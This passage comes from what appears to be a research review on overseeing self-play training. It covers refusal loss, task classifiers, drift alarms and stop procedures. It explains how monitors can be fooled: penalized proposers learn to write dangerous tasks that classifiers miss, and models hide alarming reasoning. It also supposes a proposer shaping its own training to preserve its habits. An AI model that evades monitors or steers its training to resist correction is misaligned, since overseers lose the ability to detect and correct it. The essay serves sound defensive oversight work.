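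Shao and colleagues also repeated the training of the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate trended downwards during training, which they take as evidence that the damage accumulates gradually. As with slow drift in the tasks, an overseer would have to compare each checkpoint with the starting model, because a fall of 7 points spread evenly over 20 tests is only 0.35 points from one test to the next, or between one and two of 400 requests.

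### An agent that uses a computer

The same study includes SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. A "curriculum generator" gives it exploration tasks that get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, before and after training. The agent completed an unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before training and 55.3% after.

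The rate rose in eight of the ten scenarios. It went from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and from 60.0% to 91.7% on multimedia tasks. It stayed at zero on social media and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tests meant to tell people from bots. Each scenario has only about 14 cases, and the number scored seems to have varied, since 18.2% fits 2 cases out of 11 but no whole number out of 11 gives 71.4%. The individual results therefore deserve little weight, but the overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

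SEAgent probably lost some caution as well as gaining skill during training. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in the VLC media player rose from 11.8% to 35.3%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more unsafe ones. But after training it also carried out some harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and clicked on phishing sites that it had avoided. A measure of its unsafe intentions, judged by GPT-4o, also got worse in most scenarios.

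### Nothing in the tasks to flag

Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from the Absolute Zero training and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly unsafe content. Even a perfect detector of harmful tasks would have had little or nothing to flag. Novelty and drift measures might have shown the tasks changing, but tasks also change in a run that leaves the model's refusals of harmful requests intact.

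The reward is a plausible explanation. Absolute Zero penalizes refusals as wrong or malformed responses, so over hundreds of steps the model practises attempting whatever it is given and is never rewarded for refusing. Yu and colleagues suggest that self-play could also reinforce unsafe ways of responding that safety training did not remove. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

According to Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reinforcement learning would leave safety unchanged if the ways of reasoning that succeed at the tasks were no more or less safe than the others. Suppose a model answers half the time in a cautious style, which solves 60% of exercises and is safe on 90% of harmful requests, and half the time in an eager style, which solves 80% of exercises and is safe on 50% of harmful requests. If training raises the share of eager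 answers to 75%, the share of harmful requests it handles safely falls from 70% to 60%, even though none of the exercises involved safety. The example assumes that a style learned on exercises carries over to harmful requests.

### Are the self-made tasks to blame?

None of these explanations depends on who wrote the tasks. Shao and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained in the same way on tasks written by people. Without that comparison, their results show that the training as a whole reduced safety, but not how much of the reduction came from letting the model choose its own tasks.

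The researchers also collected the problems that the smaller coding model had solved correctly during self-play, and trained the original model to imitate the solutions. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They suggest that "optimization pressure" may be the main cause of the decline. The experiment doesn't isolate that pressure, since imitation is also a form of optimization, but it does show that training on harmless solutions can make a model less safe even without a self-play loop running during training.

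Cho and colleagues come closer to making the missing comparison. They found that the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points on average after models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding problems from existing datasets. The rate rose by about 25 points after imitation training on reasoning examples. They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains safety.

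The average makes this look more reassuring than it is. On the largest of the five test sets, with 1,000 requests, the harmful rate rose in four of the six comparisons. It went from 9.9% to 15.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model, a rise too large to put down to chance. The average fell mainly because of two models that started from a mathematics model with a harmful rate of 62.6%.

One comparison starts from the same general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as Absolute Zero. After training on mathematics problems from existing datasets, its harmful rate across all five test sets combined rose from about 26.0% to 28.6%. The Absolute Zero version's safety score on HarmBench fell by 4.5 points. The prompts and requests were different, and both changes are small enough that chance could explain the difference between them.

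Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found much larger falls in refusal rates in three assistant models that started with strong safeguards. The models initially refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests, but only about 70–75% after 500 steps of either Absolute Zero or another method, EVOL-RL.

The EVOL-RL results may be a rough control for the effect of self-made tasks. Liu and colleagues describe EVOL-RL's problems as self-generated, but they also say they used the original datasets. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the original work on EVOL-RL, trains the model on existing competition mathematics questions, and the model generates only the answers that serve as labels. If Liu and colleagues did the same, refusals fell about as far without self-made tasks as with them. Under EVOL-RL, they found that refusal rates fell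 from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama.

These numbers warrant caution. The paper gives the same final figure, 69.85%, for two different models, and it gives two values for one of its main settings. The finding that reinforcement learning on existing questions sharply reduces refusals also conflicts with the results of Cho and colleagues, who measured mostly small changes. Their method includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which may explain some of the difference.

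On present evidence, a self-made curriculum doesn't seem necessary for refusals to weaken, and nobody has shown that it makes the problem worse. A proper test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, with the same solver reward, on three kinds of tasks:

- tasks that the model writes as it trains;
- a recording of the tasks from another self-play run, in their original order;
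- tasks of the same type and difficulty that people have written.

If refusals fell by 7 points with self-made tasks and by 6 with human-written ones, letting the model write its own tasks would account for only one point of the drop. Comparing these results with those from the recorded tasks would show whether it matters that the tasks respond to this particular solver. Such comparisons are feasible because researchers already make them for ability. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter agent to use simulated apps. The agent completed 59.67% of test tasks after self-play and 62.65% after training on human-annotated tasks. Running refusal tests on both versions would have taken little extra work.

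### Measures that look for danger

A blocklist, such as Absolute Zero's list of forbidden modules, is the simplest way to screen tasks for danger. It takes little compute, applies to every task and gives the same answer each time. But a module list can't detect harmful logic in a program that imports nothing. The core of a ransomware program, for example, scrambles a list of bytes so that only someone with a key can restore it, and a proposer could present this as a list exercise. The list also blocks harmless programs, such as one that reads the clock to print the date.

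A classifier reads the whole task and estimates whether it is harmful. Existing safety classifiers mostly judge a model's responses, so an overseer would have to test them again on tasks. Two classifiers can also disagree. Cho and colleagues used two to judge the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to requests for hate speech, before and after it trained on mathematics. One classifier's average harmfulness score fell from 1.25 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the share of responses that the other classified as harmful rose from 15.7% to 16.9%. An overseer with only one classifier could have concluded that the responses had become less harmful or more harmful, depending on which one they used.

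A general language model can act as a classifier, but its performance depends heavily on its instructions. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of 371 popular software projects and asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The models refused between 1 and 27 of the projects. When the instructions told the model to check whether the project was safe, refusals by the best of the six rose from 7% to 69%, which still let through almost a third of the projects. The test contained only malicious projects, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the same instructions would reject.

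Another option is to measure how close a task is to known hazardous examples. The calculation is the same as for novelty with one neighbour, except that it uses a list of hazards instead of earlier tasks, and a small distance is the warning sign:

h(x) = the smallest distance d(x, z) to any example z on the list.

If the list contains only "encrypt files", the earlier scheme, which describes tasks by subject and operation, gives a task on encrypting files a distance of 0 whether it is the first or the 500th. This measure therefore covers the familiar dangers that novelty misses. Hiding files has a distance of 0.5, but so does encrypting messages, which is usually harmless. Sorting numbers correctly except during a test has the maximum distance of 1 because nothing on the list resembles it. Benchmarks such as RedCode-Gen could supply examples, but they contain malware requests rather than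 puzzles, so an embedding might separate them from a proposer's tasks by format alone.

Grouping tasks by topic makes it practical for people to review a whole curriculum. If 96,000 tasks form 300 groups, reading five from each means reading 1,500. If half the tasks in a group are dangerous, five random ones will include a dangerous one 97% of the time, but the chance falls to 41% if only 10% are dangerous. Topic groups are also the best way to notice harmless tasks that add up to a dangerous ability, because a reader can see, for example, that file formats, crashes and very small programs are all taking a growing share of the curriculum.

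### Testing the model instead of the tasks

None of these methods would have revealed the weakened refusals in Absolute Zero. An overseer can detect the weakening by giving the same harmful requests to successive checkpoints. Testing with all 400 HarmBench requests every 10 steps for 200 steps requires about 8,000 responses. Scoring the proposals over the same period takes up to 307,200 solver attempts, so the tests would add less than 3%.

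Ability tests work the same way. An overseer concerned about hacking could ask each checkpoint to find flaws in a fixed set of programs. This measures what the model has learned from harmless tasks, so nobody has to infer it from the tasks themselves. It works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

A refusal test also needs harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues included 1,000 harmless requests for this reason. An overseer could also count the unsafe answers in which the model first reasoned its way out of refusing, as *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) does for models trained on harmless mathematics and coding. This count could help separate a model that no longer recognizes a harmful request from one that recognizes it and finds an excuse to answer.

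The interval between tests matters if safety can fall suddenly. Shao and colleagues saw a sudden fall in a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations but did not change its weights. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed after it gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. Weights may change more smoothly, as the HarmBench trend suggests, but two short runs can't rule out sudden changes. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that tests of self-improving robots should follow the whole course of their changes, and propose a "safety-regression rate" as one measure.

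### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Even a good classifier gives mostly false alarms when dangerous tasks are rare. Suppose a run produces 100,000 tasks, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier detects 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about nine dangerous tasks and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
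| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flagged tasks are dangerous, or about 0.9%. In general, if a share q of tasks is dangerous, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of flags that are real = qd / [qd + (1 − q)f].

For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Improving detection hardly helps, because even a classifier that caught all ten dangerous tasks would produce 1,010 flags. The result depends on how rare the dangerous tasks are. With 1,000 of them, about 48% of the flags would be real.

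The classifier is still useful. At two minutes per task, someone could read the 1,009 flagged tasks in about 34 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take over 3,300. A flagged task is also about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as a task picked at random. False alarms are a much bigger problem if each flag stops training automatically. With 192 proposals per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first step is about 85%.

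A second classifier with the same error rates would reduce the 1,009 flags to about 18, eight of them real, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Both might wrongly flag an exercise about "killing" a process, for example. If the second classifier also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, about 508 flags would remain and fewer than 2% would be real. It would therefore help if the second check worked differently, such as by running the program and watching what it does.

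### What novelty can still add

Novelty alone is a poor way to find dangerous tasks. If 10 of 100,000 tasks are dangerous and danger is unrelated to novelty, the 1,000 most novel tasks will contain 0.1 dangerous ones on average, the same as 1,000 random tasks. The two are probably related in some runs, because a proposer that starts with list exercises has to write something new before it can write anything dangerous. But random programs and tasks on harmless new subjects also rank high in novelty, and they may be far more common than dangerous tasks.

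Novelty is more useful for deciding which flagged tasks people read first. Many of the 1,000 false alarms are probably variations on a few harmless exercises. Once someone has read a few tasks about killing processes, the next one can wait, and a flagged task unlike any of them should be read first.

For this purpose, an overseer should measure novelty against the tasks that people have reviewed and judged harmless, rather than against all earlier tasks. The 500th password exercise would still count as new if nobody had reviewed the other 499. This small change to the archive fixes much of the problem with familiar dangers, but it makes reviewers' mistakes more harmful, because wrongly approving one dangerous task moves similar ones down the list.

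Novelty can also show where a classifier is least reliable. A 90% detection rate applies to tasks like those in the classifier's tests. Suppose five of the ten dangerous tasks are of a kind new to the classifier, and it detects only 30% of those. On average, it would then detect six of the ten instead of nine. A low danger score should therefore count for less when a task is far from all the classifier's test examples, and people should read some of these tasks even though nothing has flagged them.

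Neither method would help with the program that sorts correctly except during testing, because it would look like an approved sorting exercise, so an overseer should also read some randomly chosen tasks. If 300 randomly chosen tasks contain nothing dangerous, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all tasks are dangerous. In a run of 100,000 tasks, that still allows for almost 1,000 dangerous ones.

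## Using the metrics for oversight

An alarm helps only if someone reads the tasks that triggered it and has the authority to act on what they find. Most alarms about rare dangers are false, so the first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse.

### One alarm, from reading to decision

Suppose a self-play system writes 192 coding tasks per step. For the first 200 steps, 2% of the tasks, or about four per step, use a network, and chance typically moves that share by about one percentage point. The overseer runs a CUSUM detector on the share, with an allowance of half a point and a threshold of five points. If the steps were independent, the detector would give a false alarm about once every 940 steps.

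The alarm goes off at step 240. The share has averaged 3% over the last ten steps, so the proposer has written about 58 such tasks in that time instead of the usual 38. The running sum was last at zero at step 230, which is a reasonable estimate of when the change began.

The reviewer on duty sees the alarm first. Reading all 58 tasks at two minutes each would take about two hours. If a step takes five minutes, the run would complete another 24 steps in that time, so the reviewer saves a checkpoint and pauses the run. Most of the tasks are ordinary ones about downloading and sorting data, but 15 involve writing programs that try common passwords on a list of computers.

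The reviewer then makes three comparisons:

- With the tasks from the first ten steps. If password programs were equally common then, the problem is as old as the run, and no earlier checkpoint is free of it.
- With the stored examples in the prompts that produced the 15 tasks. If most of those prompts contained the same earlier task, that task is probably spreading through the buffer. Otherwise the reward is a likelier cause.
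- Between the model at step 200 and the model at step 240, on the same refusal and hacking tests. If the model now solves 25% of a fixed set of break-in exercises instead of 10%, it has already learned something that deleting the tasks won't undo.

Someone outside the training team should make the decision, because the team has a reason to keep the run going. If the tasks had all been harmless, the run could resume.

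Returning to the checkpoint from step 200 would discard 40 steps, a sixth of the run so far. The developer would have to restore the buffer as well as the weights. If the 15 tasks stayed in the buffer among roughly 30,000 others, and each of the 128 prompts per step included six stored tasks chosen at random, the 15 tasks would appear in about 19 prompts over the next 50 steps.

The new run might also drift in the same direction, since its reward hasn't changed. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) propose running an open-ended system for a while, then splitting it into copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. If four of five copies from step 200 began writing password programs, the cause would probably be something they share, such as the reward or the starting model, whereas chance would be a better explanation if only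 one did. Running five copies for 40 steps each would take 200 steps of computing, so the experiment is practical mainly for small models.

The developer could also restrict the proposer, for example by blocking network modules or removing some examples from its prompt. A filter can keep the password tasks away from the solver, but if rejected tasks receive zero reward, the filter also penalizes the proposer, because training compares each reward with an average. To avoid this, the developer would have to leave the rejected tasks out of the proposer's update.

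Stopping the run is the right choice if the model has already gained a dangerous ability, or if nobody can explain the change and it returns after a restart. The saved checkpoints then need protection, since they may contain the same ability.

Yu and colleagues propose automating some of these responses, but they haven't tested the ideas. Their system would rely more on human examples when the variety of tasks shrinks, and return to a secure checkpoint when records of where the data came from suggest tampering. It would also periodically rescore random samples and withhold a batch if the scores had changed too much. Automation would suit the reversible steps best, such as withholding a batch until someone has read it.

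### What OpenAI reported about stopping runs

Late in 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of how it monitors and stops reinforcement learning. One of these, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

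*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives more detail about these guidelines, which OpenAI was still putting into practice. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The automatic pause seems especially valuable for curriculum alarms, which are easy to leave until the next day.

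OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response. The layers are probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Sheth and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for open-ended systems, in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable and expensive ones.

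OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers containment of models during research and monitoring after deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test.

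The triggers in these accounts are unanswered alerts, internet access and orders from people, and none involves tasks that a model writes for itself. The checks on training material that 卜 describes apply to datasets and reinforcement learning environments, but a review before the run can't cover tasks that don't exist yet. OpenAI also uses agents to find and repair faulty environments, and a developer could probably extend this kind of check to new tasks as they appear.

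A fast stop matters most when a model is actively doing something harmful. In the password example, faster review would help more than a faster stop. Stopping takes seconds, but the proposer had been drifting for ten steps before the alarm, and the reviewer needed two hours to find out why.

### Tying the curriculum to outside material

Developers can also make drift less likely by giving the proposer material from outside the loop. SPICE gives it documents to build tasks from, and R-Few gives it a few examples written or labelled by people. Wei and colleagues compare both with self-play systems that use no outside tasks. One of these is their own system, DiagEvo, which aims new questions at the solver's past errors. The scores are average percentages on nine reasoning benchmarks.

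| System | Outside material | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | 41.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Absolute Zero | none | 46.9 | 52.8 | 35.5 |
| R-Zero | none | 47.9 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| SPICE | documents | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| R-Few | human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 | – |
| DiagEvo | no tasks | 53.5 | 57.4 | 41.9 |

SPICE and R-Few both outperform R-Zero, although SPICE's lead on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model is only 0.1 points. Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero and DiagEvo themselves but took the scores for Absolute Zero, SPICE and R-Few from another paper, so small differences may come from the setup. DiagEvo's higher scores suggest that learning can improve without outside tasks, but DiagEvo still gets outside help from a separate, frozen model that diagnoses errors.

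These benchmarks measure only reasoning, so they can't show whether documents or human examples made the tasks more varied, or whether the trained models still refused harmful requests.

The prompting experiment by Yu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about variety. Their reference pool of 175 human-written instructions had a Vendi score of 20.0. All four ways of using examples moved the models' queries closer to that pool. Two of them kept the queries about as varied as the pool, while drawing on the whole dataset made them much more varied. An overseer would welcome tasks that are both more varied and closer to what people write, but the experiment involved no training, so the effect might fade once the proposer is trained with a reward.

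Including an external reference point in the prompt doesn't always prevent drift. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) trains a model to solve one difficult programming problem by practising on easier problems that it writes itself. The prompt for writing these problems always includes the target problem and an instruction to stay relevant to it. Even so, the similarity in wording between the model's problems and the target peaked early in training and then declined.

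Outside material can also introduce dangers. A document collection may include instructions for making weapons, and Yu and colleagues warn that self-play could amplify a small amount of poisoned data by replaying and rewarding it.

Replay, which trains the solver again on tasks from earlier in the run, ties the curriculum to its own past rather than to anything outside the run. In Test-Time Self-Play, each step uses 16 new problems and 32 old ones whose most recent solve rate was between 10% and 80%.

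Replay slows changes in the curriculum more than changes in the proposals. Suppose a proposer with these settings has written 1,600 problems and then switches entirely to network code. Ten steps later, all its new problems are about network code, but the topic makes up only about 39% of the curriculum if the replayed problems are a random sample of the history. An overseer who tracks only the curriculum will therefore detect the switch later, but the solver will have trained on fewer of the new tasks by then.

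Yu and colleagues point out that old tasks lose value as the solver improves, and suggest reassessing them periodically. Test-Time Self-Play updates a problem's success rate whenever it replays the problem, but it never replays one whose last recorded rate was outside the range. If the solver has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem, it will fail all eight attempts about 34% of the time, and the problem is then permanently excluded from replay. For the same reason, replay won't reveal whether the solver has forgotten how to solve a problem it once mastered.

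Yoshiyama and colleagues didn't train a version without replay, so replay's contribution to performance and variety is unknown. They also didn't test the safety of the trained models.

### When a measure becomes a reward

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In self-play, a developer might reward the proposer for a high diversity score or penalize it for tasks that a classifier flags as dangerous. The proposer can then improve its reward either by writing better tasks or by exploiting the measure's mistakes, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

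Suppose a proposer writes 200 dangerous tasks and a classifier flags 180 of them. The developer then penalizes flagged tasks, and in the next run of the same length the classifier flags only 9. If the proposer still writes 20 tasks of the kind the classifier misses, the total has fallen from 200 to 29. The penalty has helped a lot, but the classifier now detects only 31% of the dangerous tasks instead of 90%. If the proposer has also learned to write more of the kind the classifier misses, the run might contain 60 of those and still produce only 9 flags. An overseer who assumed that the detection rate was still 90% would then estimate that the run contained 10 dangerous tasks, when it contained 69.

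Developers can still sometimes use a measure as a reward. R-Diverse's penalty for similarity, for example, seems to have reduced repetition. But once a measure affects the reward, an overseer needs different evidence to check whether the measure still works. The best evidence comes from people reading a random sample of tasks, including tasks the classifier didn't flag.

Choosing between runs can weaken a measure even if no reward uses it. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of bad runs, and a developer restarts from a checkpoint whenever the monitor flags one. If every attempt is bad and the misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. The developer might then keep that run and believe the restart solved the problem. An overseer should therefore count the restarts and demand stronger evidence after each one.

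The same problem arises with the model's reasoning text. If the reward penalizes alarming passages, the model may learn to leave them out while still writing the same tasks. A section of OpenAI's page on detecting misalignment covers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade.

### Recording without rewarding

In Test-Time Self-Play, Yoshiyama and colleagues logged several measures of the curriculum only for analysis, and did not use them to reward the proposer, filter problems or choose checkpoints. They trained a separate copy of the system for 50 steps on each of 28 target problems. Training raised the average success rate over eight attempts by 35 percentage points, although the system had no way to check answers to its target problem.

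The logs include the number of invalid problems, the variety of the model's output and the solver's performance compared with that of a frozen copy of the starting model. Another diagnostic compares the average proposer reward with the average of the four highest rewards in each step, which can show a gap that the overall average alone would not. The overall average stayed low while the top four were much higher, so a small part of each batch probably supplied most of the useful practice.

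The two results most relevant to drift appear to conflict. New problems kept adding variety, as measured by the Vendi score of the reference programs, but the similarity of their wording to the target's peaked early and then fell. Most of the improvement on the target came in the first ten steps, so the curriculum kept changing long after performance had levelled off.

The later problems may have taught useful parts of the solution in different words. In one of the paper's examples, the target asks for the greatest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, and the proposer breaks this into problems about counting divisors. The proposer may instead have drifted toward problems that weren't useful. Neither measure can distinguish these two possibilities, but the fall in similarity is at least believable because similarity wasn't part of the reward. If it had been, the proposer could have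 kept it high by copying phrases from the target.

The rise in variety is weaker evidence. The prompt requires each problem to differ at least slightly from earlier ones, so the proposer might have varied them even without a reward for doing so. The logged figure is also cumulative, so it can keep rising while each new batch adds less. An overseer should look at how much variety each new batch adds.

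Yoshiyama and colleagues warn that a proposer can drift towards problems that exploit its reward, and recommend actively monitoring the stability of training. Recording a measure doesn't prevent drift, so someone still has to act on what it shows. A developer could put one measure into the reward and keep another for the overseer, hidden from the people who tune the training. If those people adjust the settings until the second measure looks good, it also becomes a target, though more slowly.

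### A proposer that anticipates its own training

A proposer that can reason about how training will change it might also exploit a measure deliberately. For example, a proposer trying to preserve one of its habits could write ordinary-looking tasks that reinforce it.

The possibility is worth planning for because a solver can affect its training only through its answers, while a proposer also decides which skills and habits the solver practises.

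Every measure of the tasks would be less reliable if the model deliberately exploited it. Ordinary training finds a measure's weaknesses by trial and error, which usually leaves a trail of gradually changing tasks. A model that understood how the overseer selected tasks for review might hide those weaknesses without leaving such a trail. Reading the model's reasoning could help, unless rewards have taught it to hide that reasoning. Overseers could also keep some tests secret from the model and have people choose part of the curriculum.

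### Control and creativity

Restricting a proposer may also prevent it from finding useful tasks that nobody would have thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a "fundamental tension between creativity and control" in open-ended search. The designer sets the incentives and starting conditions, then waits to see what emerges. They compare this role to regulating an economy and argue that it gives the designer less control than specifying a single product would.

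Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons more effective. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which probably slows progress a great deal. Neither arrangement is clearly right, and Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

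Biology has examples of both success and failure in steering open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape what such a process has produced. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Developers have an important advantage over ecologists because they can return a training run to an earlier checkpoint.

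Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This seems too strong. It might be true of a system that is already as good as it can be on all three, but many of the tasks that current self-play systems set themselves are useless. Removing them could speed up learning without reducing useful novelty or safety.

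Suggested limits include keeping exploration close to behaviour that is known to be safe and capping how much tasks can change at a time. Both limits need to be measured from a fixed reference. If they were measured from the latest approved tasks, small changes could still add up without limit.

The results for SPICE and R-Few support a more optimistic view of the conflict. Both restrict the proposer somewhat by tying it to outside material, yet both score at least as well as R-Zero. A developer who would use documents or human examples for performance anyway may sacrifice little to get the safety benefit of a narrower curriculum. This view is convincing for mathematics and general reasoning, where a well-chosen collection of documents can cover most of what the developer wants to teach.

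The case for limiting the subject matter of tasks is less convincing when the dangerous tasks are similar to the useful ones. A developer who wants a model to find and repair security flaws can't exclude every task about breaking into computers without losing some of the ability they are trying to train. They would have to rely more on containment, tests of the model and people who read the tasks.
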